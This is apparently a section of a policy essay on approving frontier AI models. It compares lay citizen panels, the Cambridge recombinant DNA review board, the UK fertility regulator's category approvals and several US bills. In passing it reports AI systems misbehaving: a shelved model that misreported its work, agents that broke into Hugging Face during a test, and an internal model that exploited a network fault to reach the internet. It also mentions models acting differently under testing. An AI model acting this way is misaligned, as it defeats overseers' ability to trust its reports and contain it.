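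The AIRA design is more detailed and keeps lay people further from individual decisions. Six people chosen by lot from each of 195 countries, 1,170 in all, would meet for two weeks, hear experts and companies, and pass regulations by a two-thirds vote. A separate committee of 25 experts would judge whether companies complied and impose penalties. They would be nominated rather than drawn by lot, then confirmed by two-thirds of the assembly. The stated reason is that checking compliance calls for efficiency more than deliberation. Disputes would go to international arbitration, which would bind companies that had agreed to AIRA's jurisdiction. Even this design would not require anyone to approve each model before release.

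The argument for lay approval of individual models therefore has to draw much of its support from other fields. The best-known candidate is a half-century-old example from genetics.

### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

In 1976, Harvard University planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared that the research could create dangerous new microbes. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard's home city, held public hearings on 23 June and 7 July. Alfred Vellucci, a leading opponent of the research, told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning its abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople (*Hypothetical Risk*, MIT's transcript of the hearings).

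At the second hearing the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Federal guidelines allowed these experiments only in laboratories with the two strictest levels of containment, P3 and P4. The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to examine the matter. Cambridge Day, looking back on the hearings, puts the moratorium at six months. The most likely explanation is that the council extended it, since the board did not report until January 1977.

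The board was made up of citizens, but they were not chosen by lottery. The council let the city manager decide who would serve. In a letter of 6 August 1976, he explained that he had considered a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens but rejected it because he expected it to set the members against each other (City of Cambridge, 1976). A modern panel chosen by lottery would leave less to one official's choice.

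The members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. They concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead safely under rules only slightly stricter than the federal guidelines from the National Institutes of Health. In February 1977 the city council voted unanimously, with even Vellucci in favor, to turn almost all of their recommendations into law.

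Cambridge gave the results of a single review a lasting legal form. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, the main conditions allowed experiments that needed containment up to the P3 level, with host bacteria of a grade called EK-2, and barred anything more dangerous. The city also required sanitary precautions in the laboratories and set up a five-member Cambridge Biohazards Committee to oversee all recombinant DNA work in the city.

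The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the debate over the research, both praised the board's work. Wald said that the board had educated itself and "exercised sober judgement". This is evidence that lay people can master a disputed technical question well enough for both sides to respect the result. But the board had a lot of help from the federal guidelines, which gave it a detailed expert scheme to tighten. A panel judging Heron today would have no public rulebook of comparable authority to start from.

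The board is weaker evidence for approving every model, because it decided only once. Nobody learned whether its members would have stayed as careful through a tenth application, or whether a second board would have reached the same answer. The first board spent 100 hours on one question. At that rate, reviewing 12 models a year would take 1,200 hours, or 30 weeks at 40 hours a week, and would also delay each release.

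The board also set a limit on containment for every laboratory in the city, including ones nobody had yet proposed, rather than ruling on a single experiment, although Harvard's laboratory had prompted the inquiry. In the terms used for frontier models, a concrete case led lay people to set criteria in advance, and a different body then applied them. In December 1977 that body was still working out how to apply them. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) describes three former members of the review board advising the new committee on how to monitor the research.

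## The case for approving categories: how the UK regulates embryo testing

British fertility regulation already uses category approval, the middle option between setting limits in advance and approving each model. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses the UK's fertility clinics, decides which inherited conditions they may test embryos for. It decides once for each condition, and if it approves, any clinic with the right licence can test for it.

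The testing takes place during in vitro fertilisation. A clinic fertilises eggs in the laboratory, removes one or more cells from each embryo, tests them for the genetic fault that runs in the family, and transfers an embryo without the fault to the womb.

### How the law divides the decision

Parliament wrote the general test into the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. Under a part added in 2008, a licence can authorise embryo testing for only five purposes. The purpose that covers inherited conditions requires both a "particular risk" that the embryo has an abnormality and a "significant risk" that a person with it will have or develop a serious disability, illness or other medical condition.

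The HFEA's Statutory Approvals Committee decides whether a condition is serious enough to justify embryo testing, and the clinic assesses the risk in each family. According to a Progress Educational Trust (PET) article on the regulator's position, a "particular risk" exists when patients or their relatives are known carriers of a serious heritable condition.

This division makes category approval workable. A disease is about as serious for one family as for another, so a committee can judge its seriousness once. The clinic already has to find out whether each couple might pass it on, since that differs from family to family.

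### An application from start to finish

A clinic normally applies because it has patients whose condition is not on the approved list. An outside expert reviews the application, and Genetic Alliance UK, which represents people with genetic conditions, writes a statement about how the condition affects patients, their families and carers. Several committee members have stressed how much they rely on this statement for the patients' perspective, according to the HFEA (2025).

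The HFEA also publishes the names of conditions awaiting a decision and invites comments from people familiar with them. According to HFEA minutes, the committee considering a condition linked to the gene NR5A1 had 16 comments from the public, a research article sent in by the applicants, and its own minutes from a 2019 case.

The committee then works through a decision tree. Some of the checks are routine. When Guy's Hospital in London applied to test for a metabolic disorder called MCC1D, members confirmed that the application and the expert review described the same condition, that it was not already on the list, and that the hospital had the right licence and experience (HFEA minutes, 2023). The harder part is weighing how serious the condition is, how likely a child is to inherit it, and what people affected by it have said.

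Members can authorise testing, refuse it, or adjourn and ask for more information. The decision trees in the HFEA's *PGT-M* (2025) tell them to explain their reasoning on risk and seriousness, and to state precisely what should go on the list. The HFEA publishes the minutes.

### Lay members who apply for the job

Under Schedule 1 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, ministers must ensure that at least a third but fewer than half of the HFEA's ordinary members come from three professional groups. The groups are doctors, people who have worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, and people who have commissioned or funded research on them. Everyone else counts as lay, which could include a barrister or a professor of ethics. Of the 12 members at the May 2026 meeting, eight were lay and four professional.

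None of these members was chosen by lottery. In June 2026 the health department drew up a shortlist of candidates for new seats, with help from the HFEA's chair, and led the interviews. The people on the Statutory Approvals Committee therefore wanted the work and persuaded an interview panel that they could do it. Each is expected at six meetings a year, so they also get a lot of practice. The HFEA is good evidence that a body with a lay majority can run category approval when it has expert advice, but much weaker evidence that citizens drawn by lot could, since they might never have read a scientific paper before their first case.

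### A decision from Exeter

On 27 May 2025 the committee considered an application from Fertility Exeter to test for 17-beta hydroxysteroid dehydrogenase III deficiency. In this condition the body makes too little testosterone before birth. Genetically male babies can be born with genitals that look female, and many develop male features at puberty. Genetically female babies usually have no symptoms.

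Five members met by video, with a specialist adviser and a lawyer, and all five declared no conflict of interest. According to the HFEA minutes, they had the clinic's form, its further comments by email, the expert review and the Genetic Alliance statement. They approved testing for the condition. Under the entry in *PGT-M conditions*, HFEA's public list, clinics may also select embryos by sex to avoid it. The Act allows this only when a serious condition affects one sex alone, or one sex significantly more than the other.

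The approval extended beyond the family in Exeter. If another licensed clinic had a couple at risk of the same condition, it could test their embryos without applying for approval, but it would still have to establish that the couple was at risk.

### The length of the list and the wait to join it

HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026), the papers for a March meeting, reports that the list had 2,001 conditions at the end of 2025. The committee considered 57 embryo-testing items that year and approved all but two (96%). Those approvals added 111 conditions because the committee often approves similar conditions together on its adviser's recommendation.

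The same papers show that one clinic's work can benefit the others. In 2025, only 12 of the UK's 66 centres licensed to test embryos brought items to the committee, and five of those 12, all with National Health Service contracts, brought 86% of the items. The other 54 centres could use any new approval that resulted.

The HFEA's record on speed is less impressive. It aims to process applications in an average of 60 working days, or about 12 weeks. The HFEA's July 2026 papers, also titled *Authority meeting* (2026), show that it met this target in May but missed it in nine of the 12 months up to then, though never by more than seven days. Applications rose from 45 to 84 from one financial year to the next.

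The HFEA has responded cautiously to the extra work. In 2026 it let a staff panel handle straightforward requests to import or export eggs, sperm and embryos, which had taken up some of the committee's time. Officials also raised the possibility of a "root and branch review" of how the HFEA approves conditions, but the 2026–27 business plan did not include one. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned legislation, did not include the HFEA's proposals for wider reform of the law.

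### Why mitochondrial donation needs approval for each patient

For mitochondrial donation, by contrast, the same committee must approve each woman's treatment individually. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, carry a small amount of DNA that children inherit from their mothers. If that DNA is faulty, a clinic can move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. In December 2025, for example, the committee let a clinic in Newcastle treat one specified patient to avoid two diseases that the same mutation causes. Another woman with the mutation would need her own approval.

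The committee's approvals therefore vary a great deal in scope:

| What the clinic wants to do | Who can use the approval |
|---|---|
| Test for most inherited conditions | Every licensed clinic, for any family at risk |
| Test for certain conditions, including some newly described ones | The applicant patient or family only |
| Find an embryo whose tissue matches a sick brother or sister | One family |
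| Use mitochondrial donation | One named woman |

For mitochondrial donation, the regulations require the committee to decide each woman's case individually. There are also good reasons to treat it differently from testing. Testing selects among embryos that a couple has already created, whereas mitochondrial donation produces a combination of DNA that would not otherwise exist and that daughters can pass on. It is also rare enough for the committee to review each case. Only the Newcastle centre has a licence for it, and the committee considered five cases in 2025.

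The risk also varies more between patients. Two women with the same mutation can have very different shares of faulty mitochondria in their eggs, so knowing the disease is less useful for predicting what will happen to a child. A supporter of category approval for AI would need to show that knowing a model's category helps predict its risks, as knowing which inherited disease is involved usually helps predict a child's.

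The approvals limited to one patient or family fall between the two systems. In January 2026 the committee approved testing for a form of inherited kidney cancer "for applicant patient only", and in May it approved testing for one family with a disorder linked to the gene ITSN1. Neither condition had an entry in OMIM, the standard catalogue of inherited conditions. The committee probably thought the evidence was strong enough to approve testing for these families but not for everyone with the condition. But it gave general approval to another condition without an entry, so a missing entry does not always limit an approval.

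### Disagreement about "serious" conditions

The Act does not define how bad a condition must be to count as serious, which leaves much to the committee's judgment, as the Exeter approval shows. Some people with differences in sex development live healthy lives, and would say that much of the harm comes from stigma or childhood surgery. To them, a public list of conditions that justify choosing another embryo can look like an official judgment on their lives. Parents may reply that they are better placed than campaigners to decide what their child should face, and that approval does not force anyone to test.

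The committee's procedure partly answers the objection, because the committee hears from patients, takes public comments and has to give reasons. But these safeguards do more to help people dispute a particular decision than to make "serious" precise. Parliament could have listed the conditions itself, but it would then have had to change the law whenever researchers identified another rare disease.

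Critics also worry about gradual expansion. The list grew by 111 conditions in a year and applications nearly always succeed, which might suggest that standards are slipping, especially if members treat each approval as a precedent for a slightly milder condition. But the committee's chair says the conditions coming to it are increasingly rare (HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 11 March 2026* (2026)), which would lengthen the list without any change in standards. The high approval rate may mean that clinics know what will pass and don't bring hopeless cases. The committee does sometimes refuse, as it did with an inherited anaemia in December 2025. The HFEA's figures don't settle the question, and answering it would require comparing the severity of early and recent approvals.

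In principle, the list can also shrink. Every five to six years the HFEA checks whether treatments now available on the National Health Service have made a condition less serious, according to its *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 25 September 2025* (2025). Outside experts were reviewing the whole list in 2026. The number of conditions they remove should be a better test of the worry about expansion than the number added.

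Other critics think the law allows too little. Some companies abroad offer polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic effects to estimate traits such as an embryo's chance of developing diabetes or its likely height. The HFEA says that using these scores to choose embryos is illegal in the UK because they do not identify a particular abnormality. It also says there is no robust evidence of benefit. PET reports that some British couples have sent their embryos' data to the United States for scoring anyway. In reply to the HFEA, another article published by PET argues that the scores have improved materially since the framework for embryo testing was last considered, and suggests a more structured way to review new evidence.

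The statute limits what the committee can approve, which offers some reassurance that its approvals won't gradually expand too far. The committee can add another single-gene disease to the list, but it cannot approve tests for height. A legislature that set up a citizen panel for AI could likewise bar the panel from approving some classes of model.

### How a panel would approve a class of AI models

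No regulator is known to approve frontier models in this way, so from here the embryo-testing system serves only as an analogy. Suppose the developer of Heron, the model that can help a chemistry graduate towards a nerve agent, applies to a citizen panel. An independent verifier's report takes the place of the expert review. Toxicologists describe what an attack would do, and drug researchers explain what they could achieve with the model. The panel asks for a better filter and then approves a class with three conditions:

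- **Capabilities.** The model gives no more help towards a chemical weapon than Heron does in the verifier's tests, and it stays below set limits on biological weapons and cyberattack.
- **Safeguards.** The filter stops at least 98% of the verifier's attempts to get dangerous help.
- **Access.** The public can use the model only through the developer's own servers, so the developer can close accounts or withdraw it.

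From then on, the verifier checks similar models against these conditions. Small developers would benefit most, because they could rely on a decision based on evidence that a larger company had prepared.

Unlike a panel that wrote its criteria before seeing any model, this panel would have heard how Heron's filter fails and could write the safeguard condition with that in mind. It would also avoid repeating the same argument for each similar product.

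But the panel would lose some of its power to weigh benefits, since Wren, the equally dangerous but less useful rival, would qualify too.

The risk to other people also grows with the number of models in the class. A second company releasing a model like Heron gives attackers another filter to try, whereas a second clinic testing for a disease on the HFEA's list endangers nobody outside the family involved. Suppose each model has a 2% chance per year of contributing to a serious attack, and the chances are independent. The chance of at least one such attack is then 2% a year with one model but about 18% with ten. The 2% and the independence are assumptions made for illustration, and the second model may add less risk than the first if attackers can already get what they want from the first. Still, a panel that accepted 2% for Heron might not accept 18% for the class. It could limit the number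 of models in a class or require stronger safeguards as the class grows.

### Diseases stay put and model classes move

A clinic that tests for MCC1D next year will be looking for the same disorder as today. The disorder is number 210200 in the OMIM catalogue, so laboratories can check that they are referring to the same one. Western Australia's regulator uses the same numbers in its *Preimplantation Genetic Testing Approved Conditions List* (2024), which likewise lets clinics test for listed conditions without applying each time.

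AI has no such catalogue. Models in a class defined by test scores can differ greatly in ways nobody tested. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved partly because it misreported its work, might have passed every condition in Heron's class. A model's surroundings also change. A model that was harmless as a chatbot may be dangerous once a developer connects it to laboratory equipment. A filter that stops 98% of attacks in March may stop far fewer in June, after users have shared ways round it.

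Even the HFEA's categories can need revising. The HFEA rechecks its list because treatment can make a disease less serious. Sequencing an embryo's whole genome is also getting cheaper, so a clinic looking for one approved condition could look for many of the others in the same test. In May 2026 the HFEA agreed in principle that clinics may use information about some other approved conditions, but members wanted to see the guidance before it went out. Officials had pointed out that no couple could receive proper counselling about more than 2,000 conditions. In *Embryo testing*, Ilic (2026) also raises the general problem that technology now offers more information about embryos than is clinically useful.

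At the same meeting, the HFEA decided to withdraw an old approval for "chromosomal rearrangements (various)", which covered a whole group of disorders. The committee's chair had said that a review was needed because testing had advanced (HFEA (2026)). Clinics will get a transitional period. A panel that approved a category as loose as "general assistants with adequate safeguards" could expect to have the same problem much sooner.

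An outdated approval would usually do more harm in AI than in embryo testing. If a disease becomes treatable, the HFEA's list may allow a test for a few years after it is no longer justified, which matters ethically but endangers few people. An outdated class of AI models could admit a model that helps someone kill thousands, because capabilities mostly grow. Since developers cannot take back a downloaded model, a cautious panel would leave downloadable models out of its classes and judge them one at a time.

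Someone also has to decide whether a new model belongs to an old class. The HFEA has a scientific advisory committee that handles similar questions about fertility techniques. In 2026 a clinic asked about a new way of ripening immature eggs in the laboratory. The HFEA had already authorised a process with the same name, but the committee decided that this authorisation did not cover the new version and that any clinic would need to apply to use it. The clinic raised the question itself, but an AI company with a launch date would have a strong reason to assume that its model qualified. The law would therefore have to require the company to notify the verifier before release. The same question arises when a developer modifies a model that already belongs to an approved class.

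A panel could limit the damage from outdated classes by giving each approval an expiry date. This would take up much of the time that categories are supposed to save. If there are *k* classes, each approval lasts *L* years, and developers release *n* models a year, the panel makes fewer decisions than under case-by-case approval only when

*k* ÷ *L* < *n*

Suppose there are four classes and 12 new models a year. If approvals last a year, the panel makes four decisions a year instead of 12. If they last six months, it makes eight. If they last four months, it makes 12, which saves no time unless renewing a class is quicker than judging a new model. The HFEA can wait five or six years between reviews of its list, which is a large part of why its system takes so little work.

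Category approval therefore looks most useful for models well behind the frontier, because verifiers have seen many similar products and know how they fail. For the most capable models, the panel could follow the HFEA's practice with poorly understood conditions and approve the first model of a class for that applicant only. It could extend the approval to the whole class once people had used the model long enough to reveal any problems the tests had missed.

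## The case for leaving both decisions to experts and elected governments

The Cambridge review board started from federal guidelines, and the HFEA's committee works under an Act of Parliament. Opponents of lay power over frontier AI would leave citizen panels out of both decisions. Elected politicians would decide how much risk the country accepts, and officials and specialists would apply that decision to models such as Heron.

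### Why a lay panel might decide badly

Even supporters of advance criteria doubt that lay members could judge Heron's filter. Members would have to decide whether the verifier's attempts to break it resemble what a determined attacker would try, and whether the model behaved differently because it was being tested. Specialists disagree about such questions, and a lay member who cannot follow the disagreement may side with the witness who explains things best.

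Much of the evidence would also have to stay secret. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that even professional outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. People drawn by lot would have even less capacity and fewer clearances. A government could vet them, but each person it rejected would make the panel less representative. A panel would also be too slow for an emergency.

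These objections apply mostly to case-by-case approval. Opponents of letting a citizen panel set criteria in advance have to rely mainly on the claim that elected bodies already have the mandate to do so.

That claim gained some support in 2026. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the November midterm elections, voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Voters can also remove a legislator who gets the limits wrong, which they cannot do with a panel member.

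But the elections look more like a mandate to do something about AI than a mandate for any particular limit. The exit poll groups voters who are angry about a data centre next door with voters who fear a nerve agent, and a vote for a party does not show whether the voter would accept a yearly risk of one in a thousand or one in a million.

### The view that any approval gate does harm

The Trump administration opposes requiring developers to get anyone's permission, expert or lay. Its June 2026 executive order sets up voluntary testing and, as MeriTalk notes, explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Trump wants faster development because of competition from China and has called demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

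Competition is one argument against delaying a model. Suppose an American regulator holds Heron back for three months and a Chinese company releases an equally capable model after one month. Americans would then face the chemical risk anyway, get Heron's benefits later, and lose some of the lead that gives their country influence over how others build AI.

This argument is serious, but it applies to approval by experts as much as to approval by a citizen panel, unless the panel is slower. It also depends on how close the rival is, since a month's review uses up little of a year's lead. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, says this is the argument he hears against safety rules, and that he wants American laboratories to work with Chinese counterparts on shared safety tests.

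It is harder to show that developers object to every approval requirement. In 2024 several of the largest fiercely opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required outside audits and an emergency shutdown mechanism. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI lobbied against a milder successor, saying they preferred uniform federal rules, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). They were objecting more to having many state regulators than to having one federal regulator. Neither bill required developers to get permission before each release.

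The two leading developers have since changed their positions. OpenAI backs a House bill with emergency powers, and Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the government block a release. Both companies may support such powers partly because they expect the government to use them rarely.

### Five proposals in the United States

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among his cosponsors. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a crime the model commits without real human oversight,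 or a loss of control.

Under the bill, developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would have to publish a safety framework. An outside auditor would check every year whether the company had followed it. A company could pass this audit by following a weak framework, so the bill adds licensed verifiers for the largest developers, those with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue. The verifiers would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models that only the company's staff use.

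To get a licence, a verifier would submit its tests and methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would have to find that they were adequate and that the verifier was independent of the industry. Once licensed, it would report on the developer at least every six months. It could lose the licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to be poorly protected. In the second case, it could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had ignored the recommendation.

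That gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but the developer hires them. A METR staff member told a California hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools (Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026)). The bill leaves it to later regulations to specify when a developer must correct a fault.

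Under the FRONTIER Act, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), nobody would have to approve a model before its release. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding, and the developer could challenge it in court.

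Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, comes closest to case-by-case approval. The National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30, to test each covered model for dangerous help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from slow officials, but an understaffed agency could let a model through by missing the deadline.

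Senate negotiators were working on a different bill in September. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, writes that it would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The account comes from unnamed sources. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

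Anthropic's private draft would make it very hard to block a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Department of Commerce could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Heron would apparently fall outside this power, because a nerve agent is a chemical weapon. The FRONTIER Act does cover chemical weapons. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* quotes a company spokesperson calling the draft's proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

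California's recommendations of November 2026 reverse Anthropic's sequence. State officials could halt a model immediately, on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it, and the courts would review the order afterwards. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat (UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). California has already passed a law creating a framework for verifiers. The recommendations suggest that officials might assign a verifier to each developer, which would remove much of the pressure on verifiers to please a client.

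| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who applies it | The public's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Congress sets a general test, Commerce sets minimum requirements, and developers choose their own risk thresholds | Licensed verifiers; the Secretary of Commerce in an emergency | Comments on draft regulations, reads redacted audits, may report incidents |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce, with the Defense Department and the NSA | The NSA | None reported |
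| Senate draft | Congress, through a duty of care | Still in dispute | None reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Congress, through fixed levels of harm | Registered evaluators, Commerce and a federal judge | Reads published safety plans and model reports |
| California's recommendations | The state | Licensed verifiers; state officials in an emergency | None reported |

The FRONTIER Act offers the public the most, but still only a little. It would let citizens report safety incidents confidentially. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review those from the public.

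### Experts also disagree about rules and cases

Experts and elected governments would still have to choose between setting limits in advance and judging each model. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, a group that promotes licensed verifiers, says of AI law that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". He prefers one broad public standard and competing verifiers who can improve their methods. Gottheimer wants the government to test each new model and say "This is OK" or "Make these changes", as he put it in CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*. Yet he and Lawler are also behind a second bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency write national standards for controlling AI agents.

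The FRONTIER Act mixes the two approaches differently. Its general test is whether safeguards are adequate to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In Kaplow's terms, this is a very open standard, which verifiers would make specific with their own tests. Anthropic's draft fixes the level of harm in advance but has a judge decide each case.

An agency with full-time staff can review a dozen models a year far more easily than a panel that must hear witnesses each time, so the practical objections to approving each model separately are weaker when experts do it. The objection that a reviewer may gradually relax its terms is just as strong for experts.

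### Where the proposals stand after the November elections

None of the five was law at the start of December 2026. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Bills the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes, and Democrats would need Republican votes in both chambers to reach the two-thirds required to override him.

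In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan was instead rewriting the bill and might advance it without him. The July text would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on frontier transparency, outside verification and incident reporting. Trahan's version would override only less strict state laws and would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new ones.

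That change matters a good deal to California because the July text would largely have blocked its plan. The recommendations are not binding unless the state legislature, which returns on 7 December, acts on them. Newsom is about to leave office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

The main reply to the argument from expertise is that specialists can estimate a risk but have no special authority on whether it is worth taking. The general test in the FRONTIER Act shows the difficulty. Suppose Heron will lead to drugs that save 20 lives a year, and has a one in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people. On average the attack costs

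10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10 lives a year

A verifier who compares the averages would pass the model. Another might accept every number and still fail it, on the ground that losing 10,000 people at once is worse than the same number of separate deaths, or that the victims of an attack never agreed to the bargain. Further tests of Heron would not help them to agree. (The numbers are invented, and real estimates would be far less certain.)

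The thresholds in the bills are choices of the same kind. California's 2025 law, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft all set the threshold at harm to about 50 people or $1 billion in damage, and Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's draft borrows language from California. OpenAI's own framework starts at thousands of deaths. Nobody measured any of these figures. The choice of harms is also open to dispute. Bogen and co-authors point out that the industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risk, and so may miss harm to civil rights and liberties.

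Opponents of a panel can fairly reply that legislatures exist to make value judgements, and that Congress has the authority to pick 50 deaths. But under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would leave it to an unelected private organisation, hired by the developer, to weigh Heron's drugs against its dangers. Congress could instead write the weights itself, or ask a citizen panel to propose them and then vote on the result. The second option keeps the final decision with elected politicians and seems the most promising way to reconcile the two positions.

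### Advisory and after-the-fact roles for citizens

The FRONTIER Act would give an advisory panel some chances to contribute. The Under Secretary would have to take public comments on draft regulations and review the requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year. Before each review, a panel could report on how verifiers should weigh benefits against risks, and Congress could require the Under Secretary to publish a reply. The bill already provides for expert panels to advise on verifiers' licences, so adding a lay panel to consider a different question would be a small change. Officials may still drop proposals they find inconvenient, as happened after the French climate convention.

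Citizens could also review decisions after officials have made them. California's Office of Emergency Services would investigate every emergency shutdown, and under the FRONTIER Act Congress would receive every emergency order. A panel could examine these records, with the dangerous details removed, and judge whether officials acted too late or stopped a useful model without good reason. It could also review releases that went wrong. Speed hardly matters by then, and secrecy is easier to manage because the developer has usually had time to fix the fault.

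This kind of review comes too late to prevent a first disaster. It may have more influence on the next decision, particularly if the panel's findings count in deciding whether to revoke a verifier's licence.

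## Which stage of a model's life a panel should decide on

A panel meant to prevent harm, rather than review it afterwards, can realistically decide at three points: before a developer starts a large training run, before it releases the finished model, and before it scales the model up. Scaling up can mean letting more people use a released model or putting much more computing power into the later phases of training.

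The table compares the three for a model that stays on its developer's own servers.

| | Before a large training run | Before release | Before access or computing power grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the panel would know | The planned size, data and cost, and a forecast of how well the model will predict text | Test results for the finished model and its safeguards | Test results, plus a record of limited use or of smaller training runs |
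| Harm already possible | None from this model | Theft of the model, accidents in training and testing, misuse or mistakes inside the company | The same, plus misuse by anyone who already has access |
| Cost of a refusal | Idle computers and a later product | A late launch after the developer has paid for training, though it can often train the model further | Slower growth, while existing users keep what they have |
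| Whether the developer can undo an approval | Yes, by stopping the run and deleting the copies | Mostly, by withdrawing access, but any harm remains | Mostly, but more customers will depend on the model |
| How often the decision arises | Least often, because one large run can lead to several releases | More often | Most often |
| What outsiders can see | Very little, unless the law requires notice | Whatever the developer lets a verifier test | Faults that users report, but not larger training runs |

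A panel that waited for release would miss some dangers that arise earlier. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in September another internal model exploited a network fault to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI has since cut its frontier training off from the live internet.

It is harder to judge how much harm a refusal would do. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety and security work is not far enough along by January. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January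 as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) quotes Amodei, the company's chief executive, calling six weeks "very substantial". Anthropic's shares rose about 8% that day, so investors do not seem to have been alarmed, though one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

A late refusal can also waste less work than it seems, because the developer can keep the most reusable part, the base model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but hopes to use its base model for more reinforcement learning and future GPT-6 models, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

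### Computing power as a trigger

Before training there is no model to test, so a law needs some other way to pick out the runs that deserve attention. The usual choice is compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. Developers have to plan it because they must reserve the chips, and anyone who knows the plan can estimate it:

operations = chips × operations per chip per second × share of capacity used × seconds

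Suppose Heron's developer plans to run 50,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the developer expects to use 40% of that capacity. The total is about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. An official could check this total against chip purchases and electricity bills without knowing any chemistry.

The European Union's AI Act uses compute this way, presuming that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Heron would reach that threshold on the sixth day. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Heron's developer would know this from its training plan, so the two weeks could begin before training does. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate models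 below the threshold.

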